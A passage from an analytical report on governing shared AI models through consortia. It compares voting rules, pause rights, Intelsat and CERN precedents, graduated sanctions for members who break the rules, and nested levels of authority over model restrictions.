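A blocked release can be resubmitted, so requiring unanimity would delay some releases rather than prevent them. If the members judged the same model afresh a month later, there would be a 68 per cent chance of unanimous approval in at least one of the two votes. However, the sponsors of an unsafe model could keep resubmitting it until it passed, unless the rules required new evidence each time.

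Suppose any one of eight members can pause a running model, and each independently sees a danger by mistake in 5 per cent of reviews of a safe model. The chance that a review of a safe model leads to a needless pause is then 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34 per cent. If at least two members had to agree to a pause, the chance would fall to 6 per cent.

The stricter rule, which requires two members to call for a pause, also misses more real dangers. If each of the eight members has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a danger, at least one will notice it 94 per cent of the time, but at least two will do so only 74 per cent of the time. Which rule is better depends on how often dangers arise and how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose 10 reviews in 1,000 involve a real danger. Letting one member pause the model would catch about 2 more dangers than requiring two, but would cause about 277 more needless pauses.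 The extra pauses would be worthwhile only if missing a danger was about 140 times as bad as a needless pause.

Letting any member pause the model could easily do more good than harm if a pause lasted two days and the danger was a cyberattack, but not if each pause lasted two months. The members could therefore let any member stop the model at once, and have the pause expire after a short period unless a majority renewed it. If restarting instead required unanimous consent, any member could make a two-day pause permanent.

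Members might also pause the model for selfish reasons. Buchanan and Tullock considered a rule under which any town resident could order road repairs at public expense. Residents would order too many, for the same reason Hardin's herders put too many animals on the pasture. A member with a rival product would have a similar incentive to pause the shared model, because it would keep all of its extra sales and bear only a share of the losses from the pause.

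All these figures assume that the members judge independently, but members who read the same test results will often make the same mistakes. If all eight always reached the same judgement, a sound release would pass 90 per cent of the time under unanimity, and a needless pause would happen only 5 per cent of the time. If they shared one judgement half the time and judged independently the other half, the figures would be 67 and 19 per cent. Unanimity and individual pause rights therefore cause less obstruction than they would if members always judged independently.

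Joint control also protects less when members' judgements are correlated. Suppose each member would mistakenly approve an unsafe model with probability 0.2. If they judge independently, at least six of the eight will approve it in only about one case in 800. If they all rely on the same faulty test, they will approve it in one case in five, just as a single maintainer would. Running separate tests and writing down judgements before conferring would probably do more to prevent this than raising the quota from six to eight.

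### Intelsat's changing votes

Intelsat ran the first global system of communications satellites. The United States had the technology and money to build one alone, but it wanted a quick success in its competition with the Soviet Union for influence in developing countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that partners made the project more useful for winning that influence, and that the alternative was a network run by the telephone company AT&T mainly for rich countries. Several European governments thought about threatening to build a rival but realised they lacked the technology, so they negotiated for the best terms they could get.

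Under the 1964 treaty, reproduced in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), each member's votes were proportional to its share of the investment. Comsat, the company that represented the United States and managed the system for the other members, started with 61 per cent. Britain had 8.4 per cent, and France and West Germany had 6.1 per cent each. Newcomers could together take no more than 17 per cent, which would reduce the existing members' shares in proportion, so Comsat would always keep at least 50.6 per cent (61 × 0.83).

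The governing committee was supposed to seek unanimity and otherwise decide by majority, and Comsat had a majority by itself. But fourteen kinds of decision needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's vote. They included the type of satellite, the budget, and Comsat's pay as manager. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so Comsat needed at least one European vote for these decisions. Comsat also couldn't hold a valid meeting alone, because a quorum required members with another 8.5 per cent.

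If the committee failed to agree within 60 days, the extra margin fell to 8.5 for some decisions about satellites, budgets, contracts and launches. Comsat could then proceed with the three non-European members. A falling quota weakens members who hold out for a better deal, and a consortium could use one for setting budgets or buying chips. It would be a poor rule for releasing a risky model, because supporters could wait for the quota to fall.

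Forethought notes that most of the committee's decisions were unanimous. This may mean that the partners wanted much the same thing, or that they saw little point in opposing a member who could win most votes alone. The record is consistent with both explanations.

The Americans had accepted from the start that they would have to renegotiate, and they expected worse terms. At the 1969 conference, Kuwait accepted that members with more money at stake should have a greater say. But its delegates warned that if investment were based on use, fewer than ten countries would hold over two-thirds of the shares and govern Intelsat, according to *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969).

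The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, ended Comsat's role as manager after a transition and limited any one governor to 40 per cent of the board's votes. The board divided any excess equally among the other governors, according to *Article IX*, the Japanese space agency JAXA's copy of the voting rules. If a member's use entitled it to 50 per cent of the votes on a board of 20, the other 19 would each gain about half a percentage point.

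The board could pass an important proposal with the approval of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however few votes they held. A member with 40 per cent of the votes could block the first route alone, since the others' 60 per cent was less than two-thirds. But on a board of 20, any 17 governors could use the second route to outvote even the three largest members. Under the 1964 rules, important decisions had required some allied support, but the allies could never act against American wishes.

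Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, within five years of its founding, so weighted voting didn't stop it building the system quickly. It was privatised in 2001, after competition and the end of the Cold War had weakened developed countries' support. Its history is encouraging for joint governance of AI because the United States, its dominant member, accepted less control later in return for speed and influence at the beginning. But everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. A country that expected its lead in AI to grow would have much less reason to promise a renegotiation.

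### Equal votes at CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, gives each member state one vote, although richer countries pay more. Its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bases contributions mainly on national income and requires larger majorities for more important decisions. A simple majority is the default. Adopting a budget, approving a major new programme or dismissing the director-general requires a two-thirds majority, and admitting a new country or amending the convention requires unanimity.

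Members can choose which programmes to join. They pay only for those and generally can't vote on the others. When a decision about a programme needs two-thirds of all members, it also needs two-thirds of those taking part. Countries that don't pay for an accelerator therefore can't impose changes on those that do. An AI consortium could likewise require a second majority among the members that help pay for a training run.

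CERN's rules suit an organisation with fairly low political stakes. It does no military work and publishes its results, so a country that loses a vote still gets the science. Even so, its equal votes were controversial when it began, and some outside observers wanted weighted ones. Large contributors to a frontier model would give up much more by accepting equal votes, because the votes would also decide who could use a commercially valuable and possibly dangerous technology.

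*Building CERN for AI*, a 2025 plan from the European think tank CFG, borrows CERN's name but changes its rules. It proposes a public laboratory that would cost €30 billion to €35 billion in its first three years. Representatives of the member countries would control strategy, while companies could only advise. Strategic decisions would need a supermajority of all full members and a separate supermajority of the founders. The founders could therefore protect the original mission after many new countries had joined. CFG leaves the exact quotas to negotiation, so it is unclear how often the two votes would lead to deadlock.

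Its plan for changing the rules is more original. The board would agree in advance on dangerous abilities that would trigger stricter oversight, such as an extra check before a large release. Members could then choose a suitable quota before they knew which model it would delay. This is closer to the situation Buchanan and Tullock had in mind than an argument about the quota a week before a launch would be.

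### A consortium with one majority holder

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", a joint project to build artificial general intelligence. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more AI companies to develop its models, and its members would agree to stop training their own frontier models for AI research.

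The United States would have 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would belong to countries that complied with the project's rules, and later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Votes would be in proportion to equity, and most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions, such as what values the AI should follow, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need the agreement of at least five of the other eight founders to make a major decision.

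MacAskill's main reason for the American majority is that the United States would otherwise refuse to join. MacAskill thinks the country would probably dominate AI without a joint project, through its government or its companies, so even a limited foreign veto is an improvement. A majority holder can also make routine decisions quickly. MacAskill only tentatively supports an international project, and worries about bureaucracy and the concentration of power.

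One objection is that a majority holder makes joint control nominal. MacAskill concedes that the United States "still controls the vast majority of what happens". Its Banzhaf index would be 1 on every ordinary decision, like member A's. Ordinary decisions seem to include how large a model to train and which abilities to develop, so the other founders might get a binding vote only once the model existed and the pressure to use it was high.

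The second test, the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, is essential to the plan, but MacAskill's draft treaty leaves it out. Without it, the effect of the two-thirds quota depends on how votes are counted. Suppose nobody has yet bought the equity set aside for later members, and countries outside the project can't vote. If two-thirds means two-thirds of all equity, the United States needs almost all of the other founders' 15 per cent, and nearly any of them could block a major decision. If it means two-thirds of the votes that members actually hold, the United States has 52 out of 67, or 78 per cent, and can pass a major decision alone. The treaty behind the satellite system avoids this ambiguity by requiring two-thirds of the members "present and voting", as quoted in the *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2026) from ITSO, the intergovernmental body that survived Intelsat's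 privatisation.

Either way, the others could not pass anything without the United States. The draft treats enforcement as a major decision, so the United States could veto a penalty for its own breach unless the rules barred members from voting on their own cases. The draft also doesn't specify who would decide whether a decision was major. If an ordinary majority could do that, the United States could avoid the higher quota by calling a decision routine. At Intelsat, the chair ruled on similar disputes, but the governors present, with one vote each, could overrule the chair by a two-thirds majority.

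MacAskill also tries to give the smaller founders some physical control. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder's leader would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If each founder could act alone and mistakenly did so in 5 per cent of reviews, nine founders would cause a needless shutdown in 37 per cent of reviews. The founders would need a quick way to restart the data centres, but this could also help the United States override a justified shutdown.

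If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the nine founders, so that at least six would have to cooperate to unlock them. This would be a strong safeguard while the model is in storage, but a weaker one once it is running, because the machines normally need usable weights to produce answers, and half of those machines would be in the United States.

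These controls make the plan more than a consultation exercise, but they would work better against an obvious seizure of the project than against a series of lawful majority votes that gradually favoured one country. A 40 per cent limit like Intelsat's would address such votes more directly, but it would also remove the American majority that MacAskill thinks is needed for the United States to join.

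### Vetoes only when the risk is high

Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, propose giving stakeholders more power as the level of risk rises. For low-risk uses of AI, the public could comment and attend hearings. Medium-risk uses would go to citizen panels and workshops. Only high-risk uses would require what they call binding co-governance, in which groups of stakeholders could veto decisions and appeal against them. Participants would come from seven categories, including technical experts, elected representatives, industry, civil society and affected communities.

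Limiting vetoes in this way follows Buchanan and Tullock's logic, because the group accepts the extra time and effort of reaching agreement only where a mistake could do great harm. The Agentic AI Foundation instead gives particular members a standing veto for its first three years. Even limited vetoes would still block many sound proposals. If all seven categories had a veto and each independently approved a sound proposal with probability 0.9, it would pass 48 per cent of the time.

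Somebody would also have to decide which risks are high. Sahoo and Chhawacharia suggest a severity score that combines the judgements of different stakeholders, but they haven't yet tested it on real failures. They acknowledge that participants might manipulate it and that it is unclear how to choose legitimate representatives for a community. A developer might argue for a medium score to avoid a veto. Fixed triggers, such as a set score on a test of hacking ability, would be harder to dispute, but developers might then design models to score just below them.

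The level of risk can also change after the decision. A model that seemed to pose a medium risk at release might later prove able to help someone make a biological weapon, perhaps because users had connected it to better tools. It would then be too late to veto the release, so the stakeholders would also need the power to reopen the decision and suspend the model.

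## How do graduated sanctions work, and could they apply to a shared model?

A member of a consortium can ignore the result of a vote. It might sell access to a customer the group has barred, skip an agreed safety test, or train its own version of the model on data it promised not to use. The other members then need a way to penalise it. Ostrom's fifth design principle is graduated sanctions, which start small and can become more severe.

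### Why start with a small penalty?

Ostrom observed in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* (2000) that the first penalty in a long-lived commons is often too small to make cheating unprofitable. A farmer who takes water out of turn during a drought may save a crop worth far more than a token fine. Ostrom thought the fine served mainly to inform the farmer. He learns that his neighbours noticed, and can infer that they would notice other people's thefts too. Because the fine is small, he can also see that they still trust him and only want him to acknowledge his mistake.

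Many people in such groups are what Ostrom called conditional cooperators, who follow the rules as long as they think nearly everyone else does. If nobody responds to a breach, they may start breaking rules too, and cooperation can collapse. If the group expels the offender, it loses somebody who may have made an honest mistake or had a bad year. A small penalty avoids both outcomes, provided the group can increase it for repeat offenders and eventually expel them.

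Game theorists often studied a much harsher arrangement called grim trigger, in which everybody cooperates until one player breaks the agreement, and then nobody cooperates again. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026), a review of the field, points out that a single false alarm can then end cooperation for good. Suppose a group has eight honest members, and each year its monitors have a 3 per cent chance of wrongly finding each member in breach. The chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is 1 − 0.97⁸⁰, or 91 per cent. Expelling only the accused member would do less damage, but each honest member would still have a 26 per cent chance of expulsion over the ten years. If expulsion required three findings, that chance would fall to 0.3 per cent.

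The review describes graduated penalties as rising with the number of past breaches. If old breaches counted forever, a member that stayed long enough would build up a serious record through mistakes alone. *From Firms to Computation* (2025), a paper on AI governance, therefore suggests a counter that rises with each breach and can fall over time. Suppose each breach adds 1 point and a member's total is halved at the end of each year. A member that makes one mistake a year never exceeds 2 points (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). A group that expelled members at 3 points would keep this member but expel one that committed three breaches in a single year.

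The drawback of graduated sanctions is that a deliberate cheater can commit several breaches with only light penalties. If the group detects half of all breaches and expels a member at the third detection, a cheater will commit six breaches on average by the time it is expelled. Expulsion at the first detection would reduce that to two. The group could make every offender give up its gains, even at the warning stage, but this would recover only the gains from breaches the group detected.

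### Experiments with mild and strict penalties

The most direct test is *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024). Participants in a laboratory shared a resource that they could overuse. The experiment compared graduated penalties, which depended on a person's history of offences, with strict ones, and varied whether participants chose the type of penalty or had it imposed on them. Graduated penalties worked better in the long term, but there was only partial evidence that chosen penalties worked better than imposed ones. The experiment was very short compared with the life of a fishery, so the result supports Ostrom's reasoning more than it shows how a real institution would fare after twenty years.

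Marcin, Robalo and Tausch (2016), in *Institutional Endogeneity and Third-party Punishment in Social Dilemmas*, studied the effect of choice in more detail. In each of 20 rounds, three players received 70 points and kept them or put them into a common fund. A contribution gave all three players 42 points each, so a player who kept the points gained 28, but each of the others lost 42. After gaining some experience, the three voted on whether a fourth person should be able to fine players who kept their points. That person could take up to 27 points from each offender and paid a third of the cost. Even with the largest fine, a player therefore earned 1 point more by keeping the points than by contributing them.

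Marcin and colleagues compared groups that had voted for fines with groups on which the experimenters had imposed them. The majority had wanted fines in both kinds of group, so a difference in the players' attitudes could not explain the results. The average punishment was 14.4 per cent of the maximum when the vote decided and 40.2 per cent when the experimenters imposed the fines. Players responded more strongly to a fine they had voted for, and the voting groups cooperated more at first. The harsher fines in the other groups later raised contributions above those of the voting groups, and overall the two arrangements were equally efficient.

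So a consortium that sets its own penalties could probably keep them lower, but it should not expect better compliance than a strict outside authority would get. The experiment did not test escalation, because the fourth person set the fines once and they did not rise with repeated offences.

Ostrom's essay gives another reason to be cautious about imposed rules. In an experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, groups under an imposed scheme that rewarded cooperation earned more while it lasted, but after it ended they cooperated less than groups that had never had one. Ostrom suspected that weak outside enforcement was the worst case, because it discourages people from developing their own norms but leaves cheats with little chance of getting caught. If that is right, a government that imposed rules on a consortium and then hardly inspected it could do harm.

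People also have to be willing to join a group that can punish them. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated a 2006 experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. In each of 30 rounds, twelve players at a time chose between a group whose members could reward or punish each other and a group where they couldn't. Punishing someone cost 1 token and took 3 from the target. By the last round, the share of players in the group with sanctions ranged from 64 per cent in Oxford to 97 per cent in Zurich. In Zurich, members of that group gave an average of 19.8 of their 20 tokens to the common fund, compared with 2.0 in the other group.

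The original findings fully replicated in five of the laboratories. In Oxford and Warsaw, members of the group with sanctions contributed more but did not earn significantly more. The results are strong evidence that people will accept sanctions when they see the effects, but they are not evidence for graduated sanctions. The computer shuffled the list of players every round, so nobody could recognise a repeat offender and punish them more heavily. Switching groups was also free, which it would not be for a company that had built its products around a shared model.

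### Penalties in old rule books

The historical record gives weaker support to Ostrom's fifth principle. In *Taking sanctioning seriously*, De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021) examined the written rules of 24 European commons, some spanning more than six centuries. They recorded whether each rule had a penalty, and whether that penalty rose with repeated offences (graduated) or depended on something else, such as the offender's status or whether the offence took place at night (differentiated).

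| | Netherlands | Spain | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons studied | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Share of rules with a penalty | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Ratio of graduated penalties | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Ratio of differentiated penalties | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

Some Dutch commons had graduated penalties. At Exel, a rule of 1621 fined anyone with too many sheep 6 stuivers per animal for the first offence, 12 for the second, and an amount to be decided for the third. At Raalterwoold in 1806, the fine for collecting manure was 2 gulden the first time, 6 the second and 12 after that. But such rules were rare even in the Netherlands, and more than half of the Dutch and Spanish rules had no written penalty. De Moor and colleagues suggest that users who made their own rules felt more responsible for them and needed fewer threats. In England, where manor courts had more control, nearly four in five rules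 carried a penalty.

These findings weaken the claim that a lasting commons needs a written scale of penalties more than they weaken Ostrom's explanation of why mild responses work. A quiet word from a neighbour may be the mildest penalty, but the archives do not record it. De Moor and colleagues also chose commons that had lasted a long time, so they could not compare them with commons that failed.

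A computer simulation by Zosh and colleagues also suggests that groups won't necessarily arrive at graduated penalties by themselves. When a central planner set the policy and could not redistribute the fines to users, graduated penalties emerged only if the simulated users judged new situations by their similarity to earlier ones. When the planner could redistribute the fines, the penalties became draconian. When the users elected representatives, they managed the resource fairly well without graduated penalties. Simulations depend heavily on their assumptions, but this one gives a consortium some reason to decide at the start where the money from fines will go, because members that expect a share may favor harsh fines.

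### A possible ladder for a shared model

The table below illustrates how a consortium could arrange seven penalties. No existing consortium uses this arrangement. In the table, "panel" means three people whom the members appoint jointly and who don't work for the accused member.

| Penalty | Who would detect the breach | Who would decide | What the member could appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning, for example over a late safety report | Compliance staff | One compliance officer | Whether the breach happened |
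| Public notice, after a second late report | Compliance staff | The officer and a member of the panel | The wording, or the release of trade secrets |
| Fine, for selling access to a barred customer | Auditors comparing sales records with usage logs | The panel | The finding and the amount |
| Loss of votes, for hiding records or refusing to pay | The same auditors | Two-thirds of the other members | The procedure and the length |
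| Reduced access, for repeatedly exceeding agreed limits | Software that counts requests | The operator for a few days, then the panel | Whether innocent users would suffer |
| Withheld updates, for running the model without agreed safeguards | Inspectors at the member's data centre | Two-thirds of the other members | Whether the member has fixed the fault |
| Expulsion, for persistent or deliberate serious breaches | An independent investigator | Three-quarters of the other members | Every finding, before outside arbitrators |

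Loss of votes comes before reduced access because it penalises the member without affecting its customers. If a consortium slowed model access for a member that supplied hospitals, patients might suffer for a decision their hospital had no part in. The accused member would have to sit out every vote.

Several of these penalties already exist elsewhere. Wikipedia's editors start with warnings and can go as far as a ban, according to *Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common* (2022). The paper also cites a proposal to penalise the misuse of shared data with fines or the loss of access. Under its charter, the IMF can stop a country from borrowing if it breaks its obligations. If the country persists, members with 70 per cent of the votes can suspend its voting rights, and members with 85 per cent can eventually expel it. The IMF suspended Sudan's voting rights in 1993 over unpaid debts and restored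 them in 2000, and Sudan remained a member throughout.

Software licensing includes some milder sanctions. Under version 3 of the GNU General Public License, a widely used open-source licence, a first-time offender keeps its rights if it fixes the breach within 30 days of receiving notice. The company behind grsecurity, a set of security patches for Linux, has warned customers that it may withhold future versions if they pass on the current one. Meta may end its Llama licence over any breach, with no intermediate steps, and the user must then delete the model. These scattered examples are consistent with Garrido-Merchán's taxonomy, which rates graduated sanctions among the least developed principles in AI commons.

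*Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a more complete ladder of sanctions for AI agents that write to a shared knowledge base. An offending agent would face a warning, then a limit on how often it could act, then suspension, then a ban. Bad content would count for little and abuse of the system for a lot. The proposal also distinguishes deterrence from containment. Some agents have no memory of past penalties and may not respond to a threat, but limiting their activity still reduces the damage they can do. The same distinction would help a consortium if a member lost control of its AI agents. The operator could restrict that member's access at once to stop the damage, without first establishing fault.

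The lower penalties in the table need only one or two people's approval. An experiment by van Miltenburg and colleagues supports this choice. Players contributed most to a common fund when one person could decide on a punishment, less when punishment needed a majority, and least when it needed a unanimous vote. Groups often had trouble agreeing to punish at all. But an individual may punish the wrong people, including those who contribute most, and a collective decision prevents this. Letting an officer issue warnings and keeping heavier penalties for a panel or a vote would combine some benefits of both methods.

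A panel, auditors and inspectors would also cost money. In *State or nature?*, Kamei, Putterman and Tyran let players vote between formal penalties, whose terms they could set themselves, and informally punishing each other. Formal penalties were popular and efficient when they were free to set up, but informal punishment was more popular and efficient when the formal scheme had an upfront cost. Five companies with a small joint model might therefore do better with phone calls and public complaints than with a permanent tribunal. The case for a tribunal is stronger when a wrongful penalty could cost a member hundreds of millions of dollars.

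The consortium would also have to make sure that people reported breaches. At Raalterwoold, a rule of 1704 set a fine of 2 goudgulden for grazing sheep or cutting turf inside certain boundary markers. Sworn officers who failed to report an offence had to pay four times as much. A consortium could likewise penalise concealing a breach more heavily than the breach itself.

### When the threat of expulsion works

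A ladder deters a calculating member only if the top of it is worth avoiding. Suppose a member is considering a single breach, with these quantities:

- *g* is what it would gain from the breach this year.
- *d* is the probability that the group detects the breach.
- *f* is the fine it would pay if the group did.
- *b* is the yearly value of membership.
- *o* is the yearly value of being outside the group, for example by using a rival's model.
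- *δ* is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of receiving 1 a year from now.

After expulsion, the member loses *b* − *o* in every later year. The total value of that loss today is

*δ*(*b* − *o*) + *δ*²(*b* − *o*) + *δ*³(*b* − *o*) + … = *δ*(*b* − *o*)/(1 − *δ*).

The member also pays the fine, and both costs arise only if the group detects the breach. The threat therefore deters the breach if

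*g* < *d*[*f* + *δ*(*b* − *o*)/(1 − *δ*)].

Suppose that *d* = 0.5, *f* = 0, *δ* = 0.9 and *b* = 10. A member with nothing outside the group (*o* = 0) would lose 90 if expelled. The right-hand side is then 45, so the threat deters any breach worth less than 45. If the member could get 6 a year elsewhere, it would lose only 36 and the limit would fall to 18. Better monitoring couldn't fully restore the limit, because even certain detection would raise it only to 36. A fine of 54 would restore it to 45, since 0.5 × (54 + 36) = 45.

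That fine could be hard to collect. *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems*, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, explains that without a central authority, a fine enforces itself only if the offender is better off paying it and staying than leaving. In the example with *o* = 6, staying is worth 36 more than leaving, so a member would leave rather than pay a fine above 36. The consortium could solve this by taking a deposit from each member when it joins. But a deposit of 54 is more than five years' benefits from membership, and a university or a small country might be unable to afford it.

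The condition also assumes that the group will last. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance each year that it breaks up, after which membership is worth nothing extra. Each future year then counts for 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the one before, and the two limits fall from 45 and 18 to about 13 and 5. A group like BigScience, which planned to last only a year, could hardly have deterred anyone by threatening expulsion. Users of a canal expect to need it for decades, which may be why mild penalties were enough for many of them.

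Expulsion also hurts the remaining members. If the offender supplies half of the consortium's chips, the others may prefer to forgive it, and it will know this in advance. A fine or a few months' loss of voting rights hurts the others much less, so they are more likely to carry out the threat. Even under identical rules, a consortium would have less power over its largest contributor than over a small one, because losing the largest would hurt the others more.

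### Members who keep a copy

A member with its own copy of the weights can keep using the model after expulsion, so expulsion is less of a threat. Suppose membership is worth 10 a year and the copy is worth 8 a year to an expelled member. If the copy kept its value forever, the limit in the example would fall from 45 to 9.

A copy of a frontier model loses value quickly as better models replace it. If the copy were worth 8 in the first year outside the group and half as much each year after that, the limit would be about 38, close to the original 45. Withholding updates is therefore a strong penalty if the group keeps improving the model and the member can't get a comparable one elsewhere. It would be fairly strong against a hospital network without its own frontier model, but weak against a large AI company that has one.

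A copied model that customers no longer want could still help somebody break into computer systems, and an expelled member would no longer have inspectors in its data centre. The other members might have more influence over an irresponsible member by keeping it in the group with fewer votes and no updates. They could also sue it for using the weights after its licence had ended, but proving that a company has deleted every copy would be very hard.

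Keeping the weights on machines under joint control would make expulsion far more effective, because the member would lose the model as well as its seat. But honest members could also lose the model if they were expelled unfairly. Project Tapestry sends the current base model to every partner so that no partner can lose it because of somebody else's decision. This also makes justified expulsion much less effective, since an expelled partner keeps its copy. The consortium has to decide which risk is worse, and the answer probably depends on how dangerous the model is.

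### When the first breach is a catastrophe

A graduated system gives the offender a chance to do better next time, which is of little use if the first breach causes irreversible damage. For example, a member might publish the weights, or remove the safeguards for a customer who then uses the model to attack a power grid.

The threat of expulsion also does little to prevent negligence, because the condition above depends on what the member gains and whether the group will notice, but not on the harm to everyone else. Suppose a member could save 1 this year by neglecting the security of its copy, and inspectors have only a 2 per cent chance of noticing before thieves do. With *o* = 6 and no fine, the limit is 0.02 × 36 = 0.72. The saving exceeds this limit, so the member would neglect security even if a theft would do the world thousands of times as much harm. Raising the chance of detection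 to 10 per cent would increase the limit to 3.6 and make the neglect unprofitable.

A consortium can reasonably set strict penalties for a few acts and graduated ones for everything else. The strict penalties might cover publishing or selling the weights, switching off the monitoring, and training the model to help make weapons. A first proven offence would lead to expulsion and the loss of the member's deposit. Late reports, billing disputes and minor overuse would still be handled through graduated sanctions. This keeps most of the benefit of graduated sanctions, since very few members will publish a model's weights because they honestly misunderstood the rules.

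The list of offenses that lead straight to expulsion would have to be short and precise, because false alarms do the most harm when a single finding can expel a member. It should also separate deliberate acts from accidents. If every leak meant expulsion, a member that discovered a thief in its systems would have a strong reason to keep quiet, and the others would lose hours they could have used to change passwords and warn likely targets. A member that promptly reported an accidental leak could instead face graduated sanctions, with a fine based on how careless it had been.

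For acts on the strict list, physical barriers matter more than penalties. The consortium could require two members to approve any export of the weights, and let the operator suspend access for a few days at the first sign of trouble. The Dutch commons used graduated penalties even for some urgent dangers. At Coevorden, a quarter of the 99 graduated penalties concerned unbranded horses, badly buried animals, and neglected fences and ditches. In 1617, an owner who put unbranded animals on the common paid 1 daalder, had eight days to brand them before paying another, and lost them after a third warning. The eight days gave the owner time to fix the problem, but a member that has published a model's weights cannot undo the release.

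## How does nested authority divide decisions between levels?

A consortium's board can't settle every question about how people use its model. Hospitals, companies and ministries run the model under local conditions that the board knows little about, and governments make laws that bind the board. Ostrom's eighth principle, nested authority, covers arrangements like this, in which smaller bodies work within larger ones and each level makes some of the decisions.

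### Water at two levels

In a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies*, edited by Ingram and Hong (2009), Ostrom gives the example of a large irrigation system, where the rules for dividing water among the main branches may differ from the rules for dividing it among the farmers along one channel.

Suppose a river supplies two branches, whose farmers have agreed that the first gets 600 litres a second and the second gets 400. The farmers on the first branch can take turns, draw lots or share their water by land area without affecting the second branch. But if the first branch starts taking 700 litres, all of its farmers gain, so their own meeting is unlikely to stop it, and somebody acting for both branches has to. A sensible general rule is to leave each decision with the smallest group that includes everyone it seriously affects.

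Around Valencia in Spain, thousands of small farmers belong to ten irrigation communities that run their own affairs but depend heavily on one another. Representatives of several canals meet on Thursdays outside the city's cathedral to judge disputes over water. Ostrom used Valencia as an example of a long-lived commons, but historians have questioned how well it fits. According to Garrido (2011), she relied on works that portrayed the communities as democratic or held that irrigators could change their own rules, and most Spanish experts disagree with those works. Valencia is therefore a better example of nested levels than of farmers governing themselves. Nesting has weaker field evidence than any of Ostrom's other principles.

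Nesting is one form of polycentric governance, in which several centres of authority make decisions independently and may have overlapping duties. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren introduced the idea in 1961 to describe American metropolitan areas, where dozens of cities and agencies supplied public services. Reformers called this chaotic and wanted one government for each area. In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom and colleagues tested this claim by studying police departments, and never found a large central department that did better than smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. The right size depended on the task, and metropolitan areas were more efficient when many departments policed the streets but only a few ran radio communications and crime laboratories. Training a base model is more like running a crime laboratory, because the equipment is expensive and everyone can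 use the results, while adapting the model for one country's hospitals is closer to street policing.

### Deciding, appealing and overriding

Under division by subject, each level has the final say on its own list of matters. The farmers on a branch canal choose the order of their turns, for example, and the authority for the whole river cannot change it. An appeal takes a dispute to a higher level. A farmer who thinks a guard fined him unfairly might take the case to a tribunal covering several canals. In an override, the top level acts without waiting for a complaint, as when a river authority closes every gate in a flood.

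Appeals and overrides can both leave the lower level with little real authority. In Ingram and Hong's volume, Ostrom described communities whose government did not recognise their right to organise. Members who lost a vote could ask officials to step in, so these communities had to rely almost entirely on unanimity to change their rules. An AI consortium would have the same problem if every outvoted member could turn to a friendly government. It could reduce the problem among its own bodies by limiting an appeal panel to checking whether the lower level had followed the rules. It could also put a time limit on overrides, like the one on emergency pauses.

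### One request, five levels

The table shows how a consortium might divide authority over a model. No existing group uses exactly this arrangement, but Project Tapestry plans the middle part, a shared base model with derivatives that the partners own.

| Level | What it would decide | What it controls in practice |
|---|---|---|
| User or local operator, such as a hospital | Which staff may use the model, and any extra restrictions | Its own accounts and records |
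| Holder of a derivative, such as a national health agency | Further training, languages, access within its country | The derivative's weights, if the charter lets it keep a copy |
| Maintainer of the base model | How to train and test the base, which updates to merge | The training machines, the test results and the master copy |
| Joint board | Shared safety restrictions, the budget, who the maintainer is | The members' votes and money |
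| State | Laws on safety, exports, privacy and competition | Courts, and the people and data centres on its territory |

Suppose the base model refuses questions about lethal doses of certain drugs because the answers could help a poisoner. Doctors who treat overdoses need those answers. Their hospital only sends requests to the model, so it can add restrictions but can't remove this one. The hospital asks the national health agency, which holds the derivative, to lift the restriction.

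The agency could act alone on a rule that affected only its own country, such as which medicines the model should recommend first. But a derivative that explained how to poison people would be dangerous anywhere if outsiders got access to it, so the charter puts this restriction on a list that only the board can change. The agency sends its request to the maintainer for testing.

The maintainer trains a trial version and tests it on chemical weapons as well as medicine, because teaching a model to answer one kind of dangerous question can make it more willing to answer others. Suppose the trial version answers 95 per cent of the doctors' questions, up from 20 per cent, but also gives useful help with 4 per cent of the weapons questions, up from 1 per cent. The maintainer recommends against the change, and the agency takes its case to the board.

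The board approves an exception by the large majority the charter requires. Only verified doctors may use the new version, the agency must keep logs, and the permission ends after a year. The state's medicines regulator doesn't have to approve the request, but it can still forbid hospitals from using the new version.

All this might take two months, and some patients might suffer because of the delay. A single developer could run the same tests and decide in a week. But the longer procedure gives a say to the other members, whose reputations would also suffer if somebody used the model to poison people.

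It also assumes that the agency waits for an answer. If the agency had the derivative's weights and a few chips, its engineers could probably train the restriction away without telling anyone.

### What gives a level real power

A level has real power if the others can't easily get what they want without it. Custody of the weights is the most direct source of this power. A body that supplies the computing power can slow or stop everyone else's work. A body that supplies the money can refuse to pay for the next model, though this has little effect on the model already running.

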